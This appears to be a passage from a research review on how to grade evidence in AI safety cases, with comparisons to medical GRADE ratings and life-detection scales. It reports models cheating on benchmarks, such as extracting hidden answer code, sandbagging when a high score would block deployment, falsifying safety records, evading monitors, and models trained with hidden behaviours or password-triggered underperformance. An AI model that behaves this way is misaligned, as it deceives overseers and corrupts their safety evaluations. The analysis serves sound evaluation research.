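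They summarised this with a C index, which is the chance that a randomly chosen estimate that stayed stable had a better grade than a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting as half. The grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss.

These are poor results, but the study design has limits. Only 17 documents received a high grade, so the shortfall from 86% amounts to two or three cases. All 50 topics ended with high-graded evidence. Reviewers lower a grade for inconsistency, so topics whose trials kept contradicting each other probably never entered the sample. Low-graded estimates therefore probably look more stable in this sample than such estimates do in general, which weakens Gartlehner and colleagues' conclusion that many low grades are too strict. The final estimates also included the early trials, which makes the early and final figures more alike.

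A newer and larger study, *Empirical evaluation of fundamental principles of evidence-based medicine*, searched 3,323 Cochrane reviews from January 2016 to May 2021 and compared original reviews with their updates. Low-certainty evidence changed more often than high-certainty evidence, as GRADE implies. But where a rating had risen from low or very low to moderate or high, the estimated effect had not shifted systematically. The average ratio between the original and updated estimates was 1.02, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.39. This is limited evidence against GRADE, because its ratings are supposed to predict how far an estimate might move, not in which direction. An average close to 1 can also hide large changes that cancel out, and the individual ratios in the study varied enormously.

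Ratings inform medical decisions but don't settle them. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* explains that guideline panels consider the ratings, then write recommendations through a separate process in which they assess the evidence across all outcomes. A panel can therefore recommend a treatment on low-certainty evidence if the disease is deadly and nothing else works. This separation addresses most of the objections that the psychologists' critics raised about decisions that can't wait.

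### Rating claims about extraterrestrial life

Unlike GRADE reviewers, who can wait for more trials, astrobiologists have no confirmed case of life beyond Earth against which to check a rating. In 2021, after several premature announcements of alien life, a group of NASA scientists led by James Green proposed the Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale. *Life on the Edge* (Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne, 2025) works through the scale's seven levels for phosphine, a gas that living things produce on Earth and that astronomers reported in the atmosphere of Venus.

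| Level | What scientists must have done | Phosphine on Venus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detected a signal known to result from life | Reached |
| 2 | Ruled out contamination | Cautiously reached, after a dispute over whether the gas was there |
| 3 | Shown or predicted that life could produce the signal in that environment | Reached, since researchers have proposed ways for life to survive there and make the gas |
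| 4 | Shown that all known non-biological sources are implausible there | Arguably reached |
| 5 | Detected another, independent signal of life | Not reached |
| 6 | Ruled out the alternative explanations that others proposed after the announcement | Not reached |
| 7 | Observed, independently, some predicted behaviour of the life | Not reached |

There are good reasons for most of the boundaries. At level 2 scientists establish that the signal is real, and at level 4 they rule out known chemical processes as its cause. The case for the top level is weaker. Arthur and colleagues think that modellers are ingenious enough, and life flexible enough, that someone would almost always find a model of how the organisms made the signal, so going from 6 to 7 adds little.

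The Venus example also shows that a claim's level can differ greatly from its probability. The claim is arguably at level 4 of 7, yet Venus is so hot and dry that Arthur and colleagues put the prior chance of life there close to 0. They also warn that at level 2, a layperson might hear that astronomers are 99% sure of a signal and think the astronomers are 99% sure of life. A reader could make the same mistake with P2, the premise that a tool reading a model's internal states would flag deceptive reasoning. Engineers might be 99% sure that the tool has detected a pattern without being at all sure that the pattern means deception.

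### Explanations nobody has thought of

In 2023 Peter Vickers and colleagues raised the problem of unconceived alternatives. At level 4, scientists can rule out every known non-biological explanation, but not one that nobody has thought of.

The size of this problem is easy to see with numbers. Let B be the signal, and split the chance of seeing B on a lifeless planet into two parts:

P(B | no life) = P(B from a known process) + P(B from an unknown process).

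Suppose that, on a planet without life, known processes have a 1% chance of producing the signal and unknown processes have a 10% chance. Suppose also that the planet had a 1% chance of life beforehand, and that life would produce the signal half the time. Detecting the signal raises the chance of life from 1% to 4.4%. If scientists then spend years ruling out every known process, the chance rises only to 4.8%. They have reached level 4 but learned little more about whether the planet has life, because most of the doubt was about unknown processes.

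If the unknown part were 0.01% instead, the same work would raise the chance of life from about 33% to about 98%. Whether level 4 means much therefore depends on a quantity that the definition doesn't mention. Arthur and colleagues restate level 4 as requiring the probability of a false positive to be below some threshold, and level 6 as requiring it to be below a much smaller one, but they give neither threshold a value. They expect scientists to reach level 6 by consensus rather than calculation.

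Level 6 partly answers Vickers, because it gives critics time to propose explanations that the discoverers missed. How much this helps depends on how hard the critics try. Ten years without a new explanation is much better evidence if fifty chemists were looking for one than if none were.

Past surprises give a rough idea of how big the unknown part is. Scientists once regarded oxygen in a planet's atmosphere as a very reliable sign of life, then found ways for it to build up without life. The same happened with atmospheres out of chemical equilibrium. Researchers whose lists have often proved incomplete should expect their current list to be incomplete too. The same suspicion should apply in AI safety to the cyber template's assumption that evaluators have thought of every main reason a score might be understated.

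Some astrobiologists doubt that the scale is useful at all. Adrian Lenardic and colleagues argued in 2023 that it would be easy to abuse and that a number can't fix the real problem, sensational language. NASA's first prominent use of the scale was restrained, however. In September 2025 the agency described a spotted rock on Mars as a potential sign of past life but placed the finding at the lowest levels, and moving it higher depends on laboratory analysis on Earth. A scale could also help with planning missions. *Community Report from the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* (2022) asks for a framework that can express what a mission adds to confidence even when it returns no definitive evidence of life. The levels would then bear on which mission to fund, though nobody yet knows whether claims at level 4 are right more often than claims at level 2.

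### Grades for AI safety arguments

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) rated sixteen example types of AI safety argument as weak, moderate or strong on three dimensions. They sorted the examples into arguments from inability, control, trustworthiness and deference (relying on the judgement of a credible AI adviser).

Practicality is how close an argument is to being usable. An argument's practicality is "strong" if a frontier company could finish the remaining work within a year, "moderate" if the argument needs a kind of research that has been making steady progress, and "weak" if it needs a kind of breakthrough not yet seen.

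Maximum strength is the most an argument could contribute. A strong argument could bring the risk of catastrophe below an acceptable level by itself. A moderate one could do so together with others of similar strength, and a weak one only adds support.

Scalability is the level of system capability that the argument could cover. A "moderate" rating requires the argument to work for systems that automate at least half of the cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in one of the ten largest economies. A "strong" rating requires it to work for systems whose output people can no longer reliably check.

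The table gives seven of the arguments. Where the summary label differs from the label in the detailed explanation, the second is in brackets.

| Argument | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Strong (moderate to strong) | Strong | Weak |
| Isolating the system | Strong | Strong | Weak (moderate) |
| Monitoring by other models | Strong | Strong | Weak to moderate |
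| Removing dangerous knowledge | Moderate (moderate to strong) | Moderate (weak to moderate) | Strong |
| Interpretability, to catch dangerous plans | Weak (weak to moderate) | Strong | Strong |
| Interpretability, to show the model isn't faking good behaviour | Weak to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Showing the model lacks the abilities it would need to fake good behaviour | Strong | Strong | Weak (weak to moderate) |

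The cut-offs are better than those of many scales. The boundary between moderate and strong arguments is there for a clear reason: a developer with a moderate argument needs a second argument. The one-year limit for practicality is a convention, but it is useful for planning. The 50% threshold for scalability is harder to defend, since a system's danger may not depend on how much of the economy it could automate. For example, a model that is excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else would fall below the threshold.

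Agreement is the weakest point. Clymer and colleagues report no ratings by independent assessors, and their own labels vary within the document. They shortened "moderate to strong" to "strong" for capability tests but to "moderate" for removing knowledge, so a consistent rounding rule doesn't explain the differences. They also label the scalability of isolation "moderate", but explain below the label that an isolated system couldn't automate half of cognitive tasks, which makes scalability weak by their own definition.

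Interpretability, the basis of P2, is a more revealing case. In both uses, Clymer and colleagues say that the argument could be strong in principle but not with practical methods. Yet they rate its maximum strength "strong" in one place and "moderate" in the other. In effect, the first rating is for an ideal tool and the second is for a tool that someone might soon build. Two careful assessors could easily split the same way, so the definition needs to specify which tool to rate.

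"Maximum strength" is also easy to misread. It rates how strong a type of argument could be, not how much evidence anyone has. The table rates capability tests as strong on both practicality and maximum strength, so a developer could cite it in support of P1. But P1 relies on the assumptions behind fine-tuning a model to reveal its abilities, which Clymer and colleagues describe as "currently not well understood". They call for further research into when those assumptions hold.

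Some of the labels are predictions, and enough time has passed to compare them with events. Rating capability tests "weak" on scalability implied that arguments from inability would fail as models improved. This fits what happened in August 2026, when OpenAI applied its strictest controls to its Astra model because it could no longer assume that the model lacked critical cyber abilities. But the prediction was an easy one, since more capable models are more likely to have dangerous capabilities. The practicality labels would be a harder test, but Clymer and colleagues did not define what would count as successfully making an argument. For example, OpenAI's monitors now read its models' internal states, and people could disagree about whether that confirms, refutes or has no bearing on the "weak" practicality label for interpretability.

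The labels are clearly useful for deciding what research to fund. They matter less for approving a model, because a reviewer has to judge a particular argument, which can be bad even if other arguments of its type can be strong.

### Trying out a scale before anyone relies on it

AI researchers could test within weeks whether written criteria improve agreement between assessors. They could give twenty assessors the same file on a capability test and ask each to rate the support for P1. Half of them, chosen at random, would use written criteria, and the rest would use their own judgement. This design would avoid the second-look problem in Mustafa's study. If the assessors with criteria agreed with each other no more than the rest did, the criteria would need rewriting before any laboratory reported a level.

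Testing whether the levels predict later results would take longer, but Gartlehner's retrospective method could work here too. Developers keep copies of old models. Assessors could rate the support for P1 using only the tests that existed when a model came out, without knowing the model's name. A separate team would then test the same model with the best current methods. If the ratings are meaningful, large jumps in the score should be rarer among models whose evidence was rated at a high level.

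If retesting old models with newer methods showed a jump in measured ability, the original test must have missed something. Finding no jump would prove less, because the newer methods might miss the same ability. Old models also reveal little about sandbagging, because most of them probably couldn't do it. The experiment could therefore show that a scale is bad more easily than it could confirm that one is good. It would still be useful, because a laboratory that found jumps as common at level 5 as at level 2 would have good reason to stop reporting levels.

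## Evaluation evidence: what each level would have to show

P1, the premise that the tests would have shown a dangerous capability, requires five things of a test.

- Construct validity: the test measures the property that the testers say it measures. A hacking exercise should need the same skills as a real attack, and the grading software should accept every correct solution.
- Adequate elicitation: the testers try at least as hard to bring out the ability as the attacker would. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report, some developers keep versions of a model with fewer safety restrictions for testing, because attackers can often get round the restrictions.
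- Repeatable results: a second run gives roughly the same score.
- A known link between score and harm: the testers can say which score would make a real attack more likely to succeed.
- The same behaviour in the test and outside it: the model does not hold back because it recognises the test.

The link between score and harm depends on the kind of test, and the Frontier Model Forum describes three. In a relative assessment, developers compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model they already consider safe. In a bottleneck assessment, they test a skill that experts think would-be attackers lack. In a threat simulation, people carry out much of a simulated attack, some with the model's help and some without. The simulation is closest to real harm, but the Frontier Model Forum says there is still no consensus on how to turn its results into an estimate of risk. Simulations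 also leave out obstacles that an attacker would face, such as getting into a laboratory.

### How a testing field matures

Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) gives an early account of how AI testing might become reliable enough for such decisions. It divides a field's development into three stages, using aviation as an example. In a nascent field, researchers explore and define basic terms, much as the first aviators mostly tried to get planes to fly reliably. In a maturing field, like aviation between about 1920 and 1950, the people involved informally agree on good practice. A mature field, like aviation after about 1960, has formal standards and statistical estimates of confidence, and everyone knows what follows from a given result.

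Apollo considered testing for dangerous capabilities a very young field. It cited research in which small differences in prompt formatting changed some open models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. It also described competing results on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models. Google announced a record score for Gemini Ultra using a new prompting method, although GPT-4 scored higher when both models used an older one. Days later, Microsoft narrowly beat the record with another prompting method. If a new prompting method can raise the best score, it is hard to establish what a model can't do.

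Readers of the essay objected to the comparison with aviation. Aircraft testers want to know the minimum a plane can do, such as fly 1,000 miles safely. They don't need to know the farthest it could fly, whereas P1 requires knowing the most a model can do. Engineers can also describe most of a plane's operating conditions with a few numbers, such as temperature, pressure and speed, and pilots stay within set limits, while a model receives requests about anything from anyone.

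Apollo's side can partly answer the first objection, because aviation does set upper limits of a kind, such as how often a wing may break. But such a limit applies only within a stated range of conditions, so the second objection still holds. That objection is a reason to prefer arguments based on restricting what a model can do and where it runs. These are control arguments, which don't need P1.

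Some readers also doubted that upper limits are needed, arguing that good testers could find an alarming demonstration if a model were dangerous. Such a demonstration is enough to stop a release, but a developer that wants to go ahead will cite the absence of one, which supports the safety case only if P1 is true.

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws on several industries to set out what would make AI evaluation a science. Researchers would need testable theories, consistent instruments, findings that hold outside the test, and a habit of refining their measurements. Early thermometers, for example, gave conflicting readings until their makers found liquids that behaved reliably. Scientists had no independently known temperature to check against, but they could compare instruments. Capability testers can likewise compare different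 kinds of test, although tests with the same weakness will agree with each other and still be wrong.

Weidinger and colleagues also want developers to use what happens after release to correct their tests. For example, officials changed the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17 after reports to a US database revealed that COVID-19 vaccines could cause heart inflammation. That worked because a great many people were vaccinated and doctors reported what they saw. The same approach should work for common AI failures such as faulty code, but P1 concerns rare attacks by people who try to hide their methods.

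They also found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI accounted for how people interact with it. This finding matters more for P1, because showing in a safety case that a novice could not do much harm with a model's help requires that kind of evaluation.

### Reporting standards

An outsider can't judge a test without knowing how the developer ran it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It criticises publishing only the results of models with safeguards switched on, because these models may look much less dangerous than they would after someone bypasses the safeguards. *EvalCards* (2025) argues for a separate document on evaluations, because the usual model documentation does not have to link each capability to the benchmark, prompts and metrics behind it.

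*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate proposal despite the name, covers whether the developer tested a different version of the model from the one it released and whether it left any evaluations unreported. Both questions matter directly for P1. A low score from an early version may be weak evidence about the final one, and if a developer runs five tests but reports only the three with reassuring results, the reader learns almost nothing from them.

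Apollo's middle stage would look like several overlapping voluntary proposals. Good reporting also doesn't guarantee good testing, since a developer could fill in every field of a form about a test that measures the wrong thing.

### An illustrative ladder for P1

The six levels below are an illustration, and nobody has tested whether they predict anything. They rate P1 for one version of a model, one capability and one kind of attacker. Each level's boundary is based on a particular mistake that the level rules out.

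| Level | Pass condition | Mistake it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated | Before the first run, the testers give an outsider a dated record of the capability, the attacker, the tasks and the danger threshold | Moving the threshold after seeing the score |
| 2. Repeatable | A second team reruns the test with reworded prompts and every reasonable scoring rule, and the highest score is below the threshold | Relying on an accident of wording or scoring |
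| 3. Sound tasks | Outside experts check the tasks, starting with those the model failed. The score is still below the threshold without the faulty tasks | Mistaking a faulty test for an incapable model |
| 4. Full effort | A separate team has the tools, data and time that the attacker would have. Another gain as large as its last would leave the score below the threshold | Mistaking weak effort for a weak model |
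| 5. No holding back | The score stays below the threshold when the model has a reason to do well. Testers also recover the skill from at least nine of ten copies that colleagues trained to hide it | Mistaking an unwilling model for an incapable one |
| 6. Linked to harm | The testers use scores to predict how much several models will help people in a realistic simulated attack, and the predictions prove accurate | Trusting a threshold that has little to do with harm |

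Only "nine of ten" is a pure convention. The other numerical conditions depend on whether the score is still below the danger threshold after the testers correct it for everything they have found. A claim reaches a level only if it also meets the conditions for every lower level.

Suppose there are 100 hacking exercises, of which cybersecurity apprentices solve 40 and the model solves 22. When a second team rewords the prompts, the model's best result is 26. Experts then find ten faulty exercises, none of which the model or the apprentices had solved. Without those ten, the model has solved 26 of 90 (29%) and the apprentices 40 of 90 (44%). With better tools the model solves 32, and after one more round of work it solves 33 (37%), at which point P1 has reached level 4.

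The testers then tell the model that a low score will prevent its release, and it solves 41 exercises (46%). The model had the dangerous capability all along, and a report written a week earlier would have rated P1 at level 4.

The faulty exercises did little to distort the comparison in this example because the apprentices had failed them too. Goemans and colleagues also allow experts to estimate how well an attacker would do. If the experts in this example had estimated 40 without noticing the faults, the faults would have made only the model look weaker.

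### Levels 1 and 2: a model that cheats

Developers have partly met level 1. The Frontier Model Forum reports that several developers' safety frameworks name dangerous capabilities in advance. But a named capability, such as helping people with basic training make a biological weapon, is less definite than a score on a stated set of tasks.

Level 2 can be hard to reach. In June 2026, METR (2026) could not reliably measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then calculates its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

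| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Its usual rule of counting cheating as failure could easily underestimate the model, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting every cheat as a success could overestimate it, since stealing an answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. In a test of hacking ability, though, breaking into the testers' own system would be evidence of the dangerous capability, so scoring it as a failure would make no sense.

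If the danger threshold were 60 hours, the model would count as safe under the first rule and dangerous under the other two. P1 would therefore stay at level 1, no matter how carefully METR had run the rest of the test.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable but different argument. It depends partly on figures from the company whose model METR was assessing, and a trend is least useful when the worry is a sudden jump.

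The same method had worked better on an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged it a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. That judgement also assumed that OpenAI had not changed the model's design or training incentives in ways that would affect the risk.

### Level 3: benchmarks that reject correct answers

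SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and filtering out the bad ones. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts.

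The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems reviewed. In 35.5%, the grading software required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem, for example, could be solved only by a program containing a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the instructions. In another 18.8%, the software checked for features that the instructions didn't mention.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the audited problems, and the audit did not cover the other 362. It amounts to 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. Because the best models were already scoring 80.9%, those 82 problems could account for most of their remaining failures. The same faults would hardly have mattered when models solved only a fifth of the problems. Testers therefore need to repeat an audit as scores rise, even if the test stays the same.

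OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the problems or solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, but it can still undermine P1 when developers compare models. The Frontier Model Forum lists SWE-bench among the benchmarks that developers commonly use to compare a new model with one they already consider safe. If the older model had memorised answers and the new one had not, the new model could look no more capable than the old one even though it was more dangerous.

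The research group Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified independently, and its page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation a few months later. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reviewers working with AI agents judged 27.4% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 34.1% to be. The best pass rate was 80.3%, so models must have passed some broken tasks, and the audit found that some tests let incomplete solutions through.

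Neither benchmark tests directly for dangerous capabilities, and a given set of hacking exercises might be better or worse than these two. But the audits show that developers can carry out the level 3 check. OpenAI did so and found serious faults in both of these prominent benchmarks.

### Levels 4 and 5: effort and recognition

For level 4, testers have to show that more effort would add little. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *EvalDetectBench* for a different capability, telling a test from real use. They showed models transcripts and asked questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. Choosing the best questions separately for each model improved its accuracy, but using more than about five to seven questions added little.

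This is the kind of evidence level 4 requires, but it covers only one technique. Li and colleagues deliberately used prompts rather than fine-tuning, so their results can't show how much fine-tuning would have added. A hacking test would have the same limitation if the developer tried hundreds of prompts but never gave the model a debugger.

Their main results matter for level 5. The researchers measured how well twelve models could distinguish test transcripts from real-use ones, using 746 transcripts in total. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal states of all six models it examined also differed between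 test prompts and prompts from real use.

Li and colleagues did not measure whether recognising a test changed a model's behaviour, and assumed the models answered honestly when asked. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured. Level 5 therefore allows a model to recognise the test, provided this doesn't lower its score.

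In a March 2026 post that followed up tests from Apollo Research, researchers at OpenAI looked at how a model behaves as well as whether it recognises that it is being tested. They studied part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of runs in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

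The rise is therefore less of a problem for P1 than for a claim such as "red teaming does not elicit subversion", because P1 concerns capability tests. But on those tests, too, the model increasingly reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it.

One of the alignment tests, a quiz in which the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, is directly relevant to P1. Misaligned behaviour, here meaning deliberately doing badly, rose from 1.7% of runs late in that training to 10.8% in the released o3. If o3 deliberately failed only those runs, its average score would be at most about 11 percentage points too low. Testers could add that back, but they can correct only for the cases they detect.

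The researchers also ran a reversed version of the quiz in which a low score would block deployment. During training, the model's reasoning about being evaluated increased only in the original version, where doing badly would help it. Level 5 uses the same kind of reversal but compares the scores instead of the written reasoning, because a model might stop writing down its reasons.

That possibility makes reassuring changes hard to interpret. In another test, which put the model under pressure to falsify safety records, its misaligned behaviour fell from 95.2% of runs at that stage of training to 0.7% at release, and its reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers could not yet say whether the model had acquired better motives or had learned not to write such reasoning down. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough to be caught, and said it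 might worry more about a future model that showed far less misbehaviour. Fewer visible signs should therefore not raise P1's level unless something else explains the drop.

### Level 6: from scores to attacks

The Frontier Model Forum suggests using threat simulations to find out which bottleneck scores matter. Level 6 also requires testers to write down their predictions first, since it is easy to find a pattern in results that are already known.

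This would be slow and expensive. The Frontier Model Forum considers simulations too demanding to run for every model and suggests using them periodically to assess the risk from AI models in general. Testers could then rely on the link for later models, but only if those models help people in similar ways. A link based on chatbots that advise novices may not hold for agents that carry out the attack themselves.

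Volunteers may also lack the motivation of real attackers and face different practical constraints, as Goemans and colleagues point out. If a volunteer gives up after two days, testers learn little about what a criminal willing to spend two months could do. Even a claim at level 6 could therefore understate the danger from a patient attacker.

### What a level belongs to

A test's level can differ between models, so a laboratory can't assign it once and cite it for all of them. METR's method gave a usable estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but three incompatible ones for GPT-5.6 Sol. The method still measured the earlier model as well as before, so METR had no reason to withdraw that result.

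Rating a method together with a model is better, but the rating has to name the exact version the testers used. "o3" is too broad a label because the model's behaviour changed during training. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers are trying to test a snapshot taken during training and then use automated measurements to check that later changes stay within limits, but these techniques are not yet reliable.

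Even an exact version is not enough, because attackers get better tools. In March, a developer might correctly conclude that nobody could get a model past the danger threshold with the software available at the time. If someone releases much better software in June, P1 becomes less secure even though the model and the test record haven't changed.

The level should therefore apply to the premise, for a named model version, capability and attacker, at a stated date. A test method can instead have a maximum level for claims that rely on it. If nobody has audited the method's tasks, that maximum is level 2 for every model.

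### What should lower a level

Lavin's readiness scale for machine learning included planned returns to lower levels. P1 needs them too, and their triggers need to be written down before anyone knows which model they will affect.

| Trigger | What happens to P1's level |
|---|---|
| An audit finds faulty tasks | It falls to level 2 for every model tested on them, until someone removes the faults and rescores the results |
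| Reasonable scoring rules put the result on both sides of the threshold | It falls to level 1 for that model |
| The developer trains the model further | It falls to level 1 for the new version until testers rerun the test. The audit of the tasks can carry over, but the work on effort and holding back has to start again |
| A new tool raises similar models' scores by more than the remaining margin | It falls to level 3 |
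| The model's score depends on what it thinks the result is for | It can't go above level 4, and if the higher score crosses the threshold, the developer has to treat the model as dangerous |
| The review date passes | The rating expires |

A low rating means that the evidence has a known weakness, while an expired rating means that nobody has checked the evidence recently. An expiry date is useful because it doesn't depend on someone looking for faults, which the developer may be reluctant to do.

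The review date can depend on how far the model's score is below the threshold. In the invented example, the model had reached 37% when P1 was at level 4, and the threshold was 44%. If better tools had been raising similar models' scores by about two percentage points a month, the seven-point margin would last three and a half months, so a sensible review date would be within three months. The Frontier Model Forum likewise suggests that developers treat results as valid for a limited period and schedule reassessment according to how quickly techniques are likely to improve.

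The developer shouldn't be the only one who can lower the rating. To its credit, OpenAI published the faults in two benchmarks it had recommended, but a developer loses much less by dropping a coding benchmark than by delaying a model. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it also warns the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight. An evaluator should at least be free to publish the level and the condition that failed, even if the details have to stay private.

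A downgrade after release helps only if the developer can still restrict the model while testers repeat the evaluation. A model that people will be able to download therefore needs to score much further below the threshold before release than one the developer can still restrict.

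## Interpretability evidence: what each level would have to show

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent, and their tools can serve three purposes in a safety argument.

- Detect a problem. The tool flags something, and people investigate it.
- Support another test. For example, testers can check whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the test.
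- Show that a problem is absent. The tool flags nothing, and the developer concludes that there was nothing to flag.

To show that a model's deceptive reasoning is absent, a developer needs P2, the premise that a tool reading the model's internal states would flag such reasoning. This takes a far better tool than detecting deceptive reasoning does. If a tool flags ten transcripts and nine are false alarms, the developer has still found a real problem, provided someone can confirm the tenth by other means.

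Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is deceptive, and has a tool that catches 60% of deceptive models and never raises a false alarm. A flag would show that the model is deceptive, but a clean result would only lower the chance of deception to about 9%. If the tool caught 99% of deceptive models, a clean result would lower the chance to about 0.25%.

The developer also has to measure the tool's miss rate by testing it on cases where the answer is already known. To be 95% confident that a tool misses fewer than 5% of cases, researchers need 59 cases with no misses. For a miss rate below 1%, they need 299. The test cases also have to resemble the deception the safety case is about.

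### Why confirmed cases are scarce

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have the cases they need to evaluate such a detector. The dangerous kind of deception is strategic, meaning that a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Much misleading behaviour is simpler. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum.

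It can be hard to tell which kind a model is showing. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities and penalising it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to conceal its bias, or might just have picked up a habit of harsher wording. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes.

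Labelling has two further problems. Researchers often get a model to deceive by placing it in a fictional scenario, where it may only be playing a role. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie may match what the model believes at that point.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways round these problems and think that each could help but would not be enough alone.

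- Look for statements that the model believes are false, and ignore its intent. Researchers still have to know what the model believes.
- Take the labels from the model's written reasoning. This is sound for current models but may not be for later ones.
- Train a model to deceive. Researchers then know what they trained, but not what the model believes or is trying to do.
- Collect cases from ordinary use. People mostly notice these because the model gave itself away, so they reveal little about well-hidden deception.
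- Build a detector on simple cases and hope that it works on complex ones. Checking this requires complex cases.

Most experiments so far use models that researchers have trained to have a hidden flaw.

### Blind audits

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that AISI ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic, in which one team trained five models and a second team, the auditors, tried to work out which were sandbagging. Two of the models did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a trigger, such as a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. To win, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each harmless model was, and they had to give understandable evidence for every accusation.

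The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise a pattern in activations. They judged one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, the same score they would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

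Probes did better than black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but the double negatives caused false alarms. In its summary of the game, the AI Security Institute says these false alarms undermined the auditors' confidence in the probes.

The game therefore supports P2 only weakly. The support would be weak even if the probes had caught both sandbaggers, because a probe that catches only one sandbagger in four would still catch two out of two about 6% of the time.

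The result is more useful for P1, the premise that the tests would have shown a dangerous capability. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. The same training also raised the scores of some harmless models, so it was a poor way to identify sandbaggers. But P1 only requires the tests to bring out the ability, and a developer can train on a correct answer without knowing whether the model was holding back. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbags to pursue its own goals may be harder to correct than one with a password.

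In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with an AI agent as the auditor. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They instilled the behaviour by training the model either on conversations that displayed it or on documents that described it. They then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. They made one model for each combination, 56 in all. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

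| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model that wrote varied passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model that prompted the target to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| A second model that wrote varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
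| A tool that pushed the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Only the tool in the last row works on the model's internals, and it made the agent perform worse. It often made models confess to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. On the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

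The agent caused some of the failures. One of its tools, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A better auditor might get more out of the same tools.

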